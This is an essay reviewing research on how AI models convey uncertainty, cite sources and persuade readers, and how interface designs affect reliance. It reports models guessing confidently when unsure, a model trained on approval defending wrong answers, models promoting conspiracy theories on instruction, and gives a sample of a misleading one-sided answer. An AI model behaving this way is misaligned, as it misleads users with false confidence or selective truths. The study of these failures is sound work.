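In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence with that of 301 American readers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose 350 questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 336 for GPT-4o, so that each model's confidence ranged from low to high.

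In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers from one model. They saw the question and the model's usual explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

| Model | Answers that were right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, small version | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

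Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the *discrimination gap*. Readers scored above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, by only 33–41% as much as the model did. People who thought they knew the subject did not do clearly better.

Readers' expected calibration error (ECE) was also much higher than the model's for all three models, with readers' ECE at about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

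Part of the calibration gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the model had low confidence, so it was wrong more often than it would be on a random sample, and readers had no way of knowing this. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the discrimination gap, because the model's own confidence separated right from wrong answers on the same questions.

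As possible causes of these gaps, Steyvers and colleagues suggest training on human preferences and stating the answer before the reasons.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanations they showed to 179 people. The stated confidence was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or only a statement of the answer and the level of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

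Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

This is better evidence about length than the political conversations, because every answer was right or wrong, and readers can't have been learning useful facts if they got no better at telling which answers were right. It supports the idea that people treat a long argument as a sign of quality. An assistant that adds three paragraphs of reasons to a doubtful answer can therefore make a reader overconfident, even if it never claims to be sure.

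### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The stated level of confidence strongly affected readers' trust. For all three models, readers trusted "sure" most, "somewhat sure" less, and "not sure" least.

Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so "sure" often preceded low-confidence answers. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, they kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match it. A match meant "not sure" below a lower confidence threshold, "sure" above a higher one and "somewhat sure" in between. In these cases both gaps were clearly smaller than with ordinary explanations, but readers' ECE was still generally higher than the model's.

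The result comes from selecting cases, and no participant in the experiment used an assistant whose wording was consistently honest. Such an assistant might do better, since people could learn from experience that "not sure" reflects real uncertainty, or it might do worse, if people stop noticing a phrase they see every day.

Matching the wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Matched wording would help most where a reader can look the answer up, wait or decline to repeat the claim.

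### The hedges that models add themselves

All three models in that study are old, and current assistants may have learned to hedge when they are likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested this in November 2026 by recording how often models hedged without being asked. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so most wrong answers had no hedge.

About 56% of all the answers were right, compared with 36% of those with a hedge and about 60% of those without one. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that an answer was right. The models' hedges had an AUC of 0.56, while other studies find 0.70 to 0.85 for models' internal confidence. The studies used different models and questions, but the difference suggests that much of the information about confidence is lost before it reaches the text. The readers in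 the first experiment may have judged the answers poorly because the text contained so few signs of whether they were right.

Models had particular trouble with questions that left out necessary information, such as how long "the wall" is, without saying which wall. When they answered such questions, 52% of their answers were wrong, yet they hedged these wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to complete questions. They stated what they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%). "Assuming you mean the Great Wall of China" would be more useful than "I'm not completely sure", because the reader can see at once whether the assumption is right.

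### Words and numbers

The effect of even a well-placed hedge depends on how readers interpret it. In an early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used first-person hedges like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

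Small changes in how an assistant words its uncertainty can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured people's reliance on trivia answers that began with different phrases. Reliance was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", and 92% for both "I'm quite sure it's" and "I'm completely sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be chance. But a model that chooses between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" for style could still change how many people rely on its answer.

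*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested what such phrases mean to people. The researchers asked 94 people to put a number on each of 14 phrases, using statements that nobody could check so that people's own opinions would not affect the answers. On average, people gave stronger phrases higher numbers, but they gave a range of numbers for each phrase, so "probably" can't be well calibrated for everyone who reads it. In the worked example, this means that words can preserve much of the AUC while making the ECE worse.

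An assistant can express uncertainty more clearly by putting a number next to a phrase, as in "probably (about 70%)". Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's phrases for probability, such as "very likely", which means at least 90%. People in 24 countries interpreted the phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but their interpretations came closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. The number is worth adding only if the model has a basis for it, because "about 70%" looks more carefully worked out than "probably" even when the model has made it up.

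### Why models guess

Developers could train models to hedge better or to say "I don't know", but many of the tests they use reward guessing instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on a hard exam. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If the test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model therefore scores best on average by always guessing, however unsure it is.

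*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. According to the paper, training on human approval also discourages models from expressing uncertainty.

A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason not to answer when it is unsure. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is more than 90% sure.

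A test could also ask for a probability with each answer and grade it with the Brier score, which rewards honesty because stating the true probability gives the best average score. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.57 (lower is better).

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main existing tests are scored, and argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't solve the problem. That seems right, since a developer competing for first place on an accuracy ranking has little reason to give up lucky guesses to do better on a test that few people look at.

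### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It uses hard factual questions, such as one about the heating value of a kind of coal coke. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

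The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, which it describes as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes right answers, so lucky guesses don't count. A wrong answer counts even if the model learned a myth as fact and so wasn't really guessing. A hedged wrong answer also appears to count as wrong, because "not attempted" applies only when the model gives no answer. The rate therefore measures whether models decline to answer, not whether they word their answers carefully.

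According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without web search or other tools. In November 2026, the rate at maximum effort was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

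A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The table shows what happened to all the questions, based on these figures and those in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted |
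|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Excluding partly correct answers, about 79% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers were right, compared with 96% of Gemini 4 Argon's. Someone who sees only an answer, perhaps in another person's post, therefore has more reason to trust it if it came from Argon, even though Opus has more knowledge.

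Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 46 when each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, but Fable gave about 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as seems likely when people repeat answers in public, while Fable is better if the user will check everything anyway.

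A model can become more accurate without guessing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, using an older set of questions, how often models answered when they should have admitted they didn't know. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Assistants that can search the web will make fewer errors than these tests suggest, but the tests still measure whether a model admits when it doesn't know.

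Some prominent rankings have also begun to discourage guessing. In its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. The 5% has more influence than its size suggests because it is based on the hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that the model did not get right. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, one more guess would raise the index only if it had at least about an 84% chance of being right. But the same index gives another 10% to a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, on which declining to answer still earns nothing.

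### What hedging costs

Assistants can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones by hedging everything, though that would be the easiest response to these problems. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the phrase appears equally often with right and wrong ones, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1. At best, the reader becomes like the person in the worked example who gives every answer 60%. The standard notice that an AI can make mistakes has the same weakness, although it may help someone who thought that AI never made any.

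Hedging can also make people doubt true claims. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 36% of the hedged answers were right. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on trivia answers hedged with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. If people treated the hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence* the same way, they would ignore nearly all of the right ones too.

How an assistant expresses uncertainty matters more in public debate, where readers also see careless answers. An assistant might write that the Great Wall is "probably not" visible from the Moon, while a tour company states flatly in its brochure that it is. Readers who compare only the tone will believe the brochure. Assistants should therefore state well-established claims firmly and hedge only claims that are in doubt. That would make "probably" more informative, and true claims would sound at least as confident as false ones.

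A single confidence figure for a whole argument also doesn't show which steps are uncertain. Suppose an argument needs five steps to be true, each with an independent 90% chance. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Another argument has four steps that are practically certain and one with a 60% chance. An assistant would report about 60% for both, but a reader checking the second argument only needs to look at the uncertain step.

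### Confidence in separate claims

An assistant could instead give its confidence in each claim that the conclusion depends on. For the argument that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the result might look like this (the figures are only illustrative):

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The Wall runs for more than 20,000 kilometres, counting every branch | 95% |
| Astronauts have photographed parts of it from orbit | 99% |
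| If a camera in orbit can photograph something, the naked eye can see it from the Moon | under 1% |

The argument depends on the claim in the last row, which the assistant never states. If the assistant rated only the facts it had stated, the reader would see 95% and 99%, and the misleading argument would look stronger than it would with no figures. Rating claims separately can therefore help against paltering only if the assistant also rates the steps from the facts to the conclusion.

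When a conversation contains dozens of claims, readers won't read a percentage for each one, so the assistant could mark only the two or three claims that would change the conclusion if they were false. Putting each percentage in the same sentence as its claim would also help, because someone who copied the paragraph into a comment thread would then copy the uncertainty too, unless they deliberately removed it.

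Experiments support parts of this proposal. Models' confidence in short answers is informative, readers respond to statements of confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues' selected cases suggest that it helps readers when the stated confidence matches the model's. But their participants saw one statement of confidence per answer, and the researchers leave open whether the results extend to longer, open-ended answers. Confidence in a step from facts to a conclusion is even harder to test, because researchers first need to agree on how likely the step is to be right.

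A good first test would use claims with known answers. Researchers could have a model write one-sided cases for true and false claims using only accurate facts, then randomly assign readers to see the plain text, the text with one overall confidence figure, the text with a figure for each fact, or the text with figures for both the facts and the steps between them. The figures would have to come from a model that didn't know which side the writing model had been told to argue. Comparing readers' Brier scores would show which version helped them judge the claims most accurately, and whether rating only the facts makes them less accurate than the plain text does.

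## How assistants can present reasons that readers can check

A reader who sees a percentage showing how far to trust a claim may still want to check the claim herself. An assistant can help by linking to sources, asking her questions or having her think before she sees its answer. It can also warn her about errors, and a website can label the text as AI-written. A good design helps people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

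### Links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and got half of them wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones.

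| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and a negative d′ means that people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding links to the bare answer made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and raised d′ by about 0.5. Adding an explanation made them follow more right answers and more wrong ones, and raised d′ by less than 0.2, within the margin of error of about 0.3.

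Links without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers, but an accurate assistant should probably provide both links and an explanation. If people followed Theta at the same rates regardless of its accuracy, they would make more correct decisions with both than with links alone when Theta was right more than about 57% of the time.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

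Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That would help, since most people in their study followed the self-contradicting answers. But it would miss many of the most convincing errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval taught a model to defend a wrong answer without contradicting itself.

### How citations fail

Theta's links all led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, but assistants in ordinary use sometimes cite sources that don't exist. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found hallucinated citations both among those that assistants produced from memory and among those they took from search results, so giving a model a search engine doesn't fully solve the problem.

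A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for, a mistake human authors make too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2017 review of 15 studies by Mogull, which put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%. Most of these were major errors, in which the source did not support the statement, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

A good source does little for readers who don't open it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) compared how people used the references of several assistants. Users paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were mostly satisfied anyway, and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. Experts can also neglect to check references. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 researchers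 copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. When Theta was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful readers were more likely to open links. Most people who opened a link when Theta was wrong still followed its answer, perhaps because readers have to find the relevant line themselves when a link leads to a long page.

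An assistant could quote that line next to the claim. People in the reference study pointed at citations more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that they would read a short preview. But this is a guess, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that the best way to present sources for checking is still unclear.

Better links would not show readers when evidence is selective. An assistant arguing that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon could link to an accurate source for every fact it states, but it would still have no source for the unstated assumption that what is visible from orbit is also visible from the Moon.

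### Who checks, and when

Some people check everything an assistant tells them, and others check nothing. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. The chatbot had instructions to link to its sources, and a button next to it opened a web search. Excluding other AI tools, only 1% of the pages people visited came from the chatbot's links.

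Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes than on the answer. People who generally trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer whether or not it was right. Yazan and colleagues report that consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, while consulting ordinary web pages did not. However, the second AI clearly helped only when the chatbot was right, and neither kind of source clearly helped when it was wrong.

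A prominent button can get more people to check. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were testing a health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button that checked the answer, some could choose to press it, and some had no way to check. McVerry reports that nearly half of those who had the choice pressed the button. That is far more than the 12% who clicked on ChatGPT's references, though participants were testing a new product and had only one answer to check.

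Trust in the assistant fell among people who pressed a button, but not among those who only saw the icon. Some of those who chose to check may already have been suspicious. Every answer was false, so the experiment didn't test whether the tool would also lower trust in true answers.

Ideally, people would check wrong answers more often than right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of a model's uncertainty about single words, relations within the answer or the whole answer. With the display for relations, people clicked on links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, and searched the web about twice as often when the answer was wrong. There was no such difference when people saw no display or one that marked single words. People still clicked no links for four out of five wrong answers, but the results are evidence that showing uncertainty in the right place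 can lead readers to check the answers that need it.

### Questions and pauses

An assistant can also leave the last step of an argument to the reader. In *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically sound. One example, given in Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you*, is the claim that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing a game. Some participants got an explanation from an AI system, and others got a question about whether one aggressive player justifies a conclusion about everyone who plays such games. People spotted more of the flawed statements with questions than with explanations or no help.

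Questions could be especially useful against paltering, because they can point to a step the argument leaves out. A reader of the Great Wall argument might not notice the gap until an assistant asks, "If a camera in orbit can photograph something, can you see it from the Moon?" But questions can mislead too. The question "Why are there no stars in the Moon landing photographs?" has persuaded people that the landings were a hoax without making any false claim. The explaining system in Danry and colleagues' experiment was always correct, so the result doesn't show what happens when a mistaken assistant asks the questions.

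*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested a related design, in which the AI explains why its answer differs from the one people are likely to give. People's own decision-making improved more than with ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate when they had the AI's help. For the Great Wall, such an explanation would start with the photographs that make the wrong answer tempting.

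An older idea is to make people think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation use checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, while others first had to do something that encouraged them to think, such as wait for the suggestion.

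| | Suggestion shown at once | Prompted to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right | about 72% | about 67% | about 40% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The third row is estimated from the others. The prompts made people much more accurate when the AI was wrong but seem to have made them slightly less accurate when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. By this estimate, the prompts would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. Participants also found the prompted versions more complex. In the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from the prompts when the AI was wrong.

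### Warnings

A warning requires much less effort from the reader. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, read advice from GPT-4o and then answer again. Half the advice was bad. One group also saw a standard reminder to verify the information. Another saw red or pink highlighting on words where the model's output was uncertain, and a third got an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

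The table covers cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| What people saw | Switched to good advice | Switched to bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

All three changes made people less likely to follow bad advice. Highlighting and implied answers also seem to have made them less likely to follow good advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad.

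That result is surprising, because the same reminder appeared with good and bad advice and so couldn't help people tell them apart. It could have helped only by making people reconsider the problem. The evidence is also fairly weak (p = 0.04, in one of several comparisons), and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time.

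On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly. Readers who feel surer after weighing an assistant's argument therefore can't assume they weighed it well. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, quick feedback taught people to distrust a bad adviser, but an assistant can give such feedback only when somebody knows the answer.

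### Labels on AI-written text

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested how labels affect persuasion. The researchers had GPT-4o write a message in favor of each of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected any factual errors. They showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans, who were told that an expert AI model had written it, told that a human policy expert had written it, or told nothing about the author.

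The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Because the researchers had removed the errors, the experiment can't show whether a label makes people more careful with false claims.

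Other studies have found that labels affect how persuasive people find an argument. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. The findings may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of political messages don't always match the messages' effect on their opinions.

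Even if labeling a text as AI-written made it less persuasive, the label would weaken true arguments along with false ones. Readers learn more from knowing what the AI was asked to write than from knowing that an AI wrote it. A reader who saw "An AI wrote this when asked for the best case in favor" could infer that the text probably leaves out the case against, whereas "An AI wrote this" could equally describe a neutral summary. Gallegos and colleagues did not test labels that describe the request.

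### One answer, written two ways

Whether AI labels make a text less persuasive is itself a contested factual question. An assistant that wanted to argue for labels could write:

AI labels work because people trust machines less than they trust human experts. In a controlled experiment on several topics, readers judged arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another study, people preferred vaccine messages from health authorities to those labeled as coming from an AI. In a third, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent. A label is easy to add and gives readers a reason to stop and think before they accept an argument.

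The descriptions of the three studies are accurate, and all three appear in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, so a reader who looked up every fact in the answer would find no mistake. But the answer leaves out that people in the third study thought just as well of the advice itself and were just as willing to use and share it. The vaccine result concerns the messages people preferred, which may not be the ones that change their minds. The answer also omits Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

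A version that is easier to check could read:

> Labeling a message as AI-written probably doesn't change its effect on readers' opinions by much, at least for short factual messages about unfamiliar policies. The strongest evidence is an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, in which 1,601 Americans read such messages. An AI label changed the messages' effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the true figure is probably between −1.7 and 2.0. The best opposing evidence is an experiment in which readers judged arguments with an AI label clearly less persuasive than identical ones with a human label. But people's ratings of an argument don't always match its effect on their opinions. The weakest step in this reasoning is applying results from four little-known policies in 2024 to heated disputes today. A large experiment in which AI labels made messages change fewer opinions on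 a heated issue would change this answer.

The second version, unlike the first, gives the reader something to disagree with. It lets her see that the evidence may not apply to a heated dispute, and judge whether a newer experiment she knows of should change the answer.

No experiment has tested this whole format. The closest evidence comes from Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, in which two-sided explanations seemed to help people judge answers without making them more willing to accept answers in general. Participants found 72% of the two-sided explanations helpful, compared with 83% of the one-sided ones. Readers may therefore like the second version slightly less, which matters if developers train assistants on users' ratings.

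### Settled questions and short answers

The same format can mislead when a question is settled. If an assistant gives one paragraph for and one against the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a reader may conclude that experts disagree. The assistant should mention the photographs from orbit, because they are why many people find the claim plausible, but it should explain at once that the Moon is nearly a thousand times farther away than the space station. It should also leave out the sentence about the weakest step if no step is seriously in doubt, because a needless objection may lead some readers to abandon a correct view, as Palod and colleagues' results tentatively suggest.

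Checking also takes time. The second answer about labels is about 50% longer than the first, which adds perhaps 12 seconds of reading. Looking up a source takes longer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and one minute when they didn't. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking, and readers are unlikely to spend an extra minute on each. An assistant can save them time by naming the claim that matters most and by giving short, plain answers to simple questions.

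### When the user wants one side

People have good reasons to ask for a one-sided argument. A student may have to defend an assigned position in a debate, and a campaigner may already know the objections. An assistant that refused them, or filled their text with counterarguments, would be less useful and would not inform anyone who had asked for information.

The argument may mislead later readers, even though the person who asks for it isn't misled. An instruction to use only true claims would give those readers some protection, but in Costello and colleagues' experiment, a model that followed such an instruction still raised belief in mostly false theories. The assistant could also give the user a separate note that lists the strongest objection and any claims it couldn't support. An honest campaigner might then correct the text before publishing it, though a dishonest one would delete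 the note.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. The table compares the Model Spec as of December 2025 with the constitution published in January 2026. Both companies revise these documents, so details may have changed since.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
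| Uncertainty | Express it when it should affect what the user does. A confident wrong answer is worse than no answer | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Manipulation | Don't steer users towards an agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission | Don't create false impressions, including through true statements or selective emphasis |
| Balance | Be objective by default, and give views attention in proportion to their support | Be even-handed on contested questions, but state clear evidence plainly |
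| One-sided writing on request | Allowed, but not political persuasion that exploits the traits of particular people or groups | Allowed, because persuasive writing that the user asked for is not a sincere claim |

The rules agree on most points. Both cover paltering (misleading people with true statements) as well as lying, and both treat a requested argument differently from an ordinary answer. The constitution's honesty rules concern the model's own sincere assertions, so a misleading brochure ordered by a tour company would instead fall under its rules about harm to others.

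Models only partly follow these rules when tested. On Artificial Analysis' test, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to at least half of the questions they didn't get right. This conflicts with the rule that no answer is better than a confident wrong one, unless the models hedged many of those answers.

Costello and colleagues' experiments are a harder test of the rules on manipulation. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted a conspiracy theory when told to, while GPT-5.2 mostly did not. The exception for requested persuasion doesn't cover Claude's arguments, because the people reading them didn't know that someone had told Claude to make them. OpenAI's models don't always do better, since the earlier GPT-5 defended every false answer that Jones and colleagues assigned to it.

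None of these tests shows whether an assistant leaves out important counterevidence when a user asks an honest question. To measure that, researchers could have experts list the strongest evidence on each side of several hundred disputed questions, then count how often an assistant's answer includes the best point against its own conclusion. They should also include settled questions and count how often the assistant presents a weak objection as a serious one.
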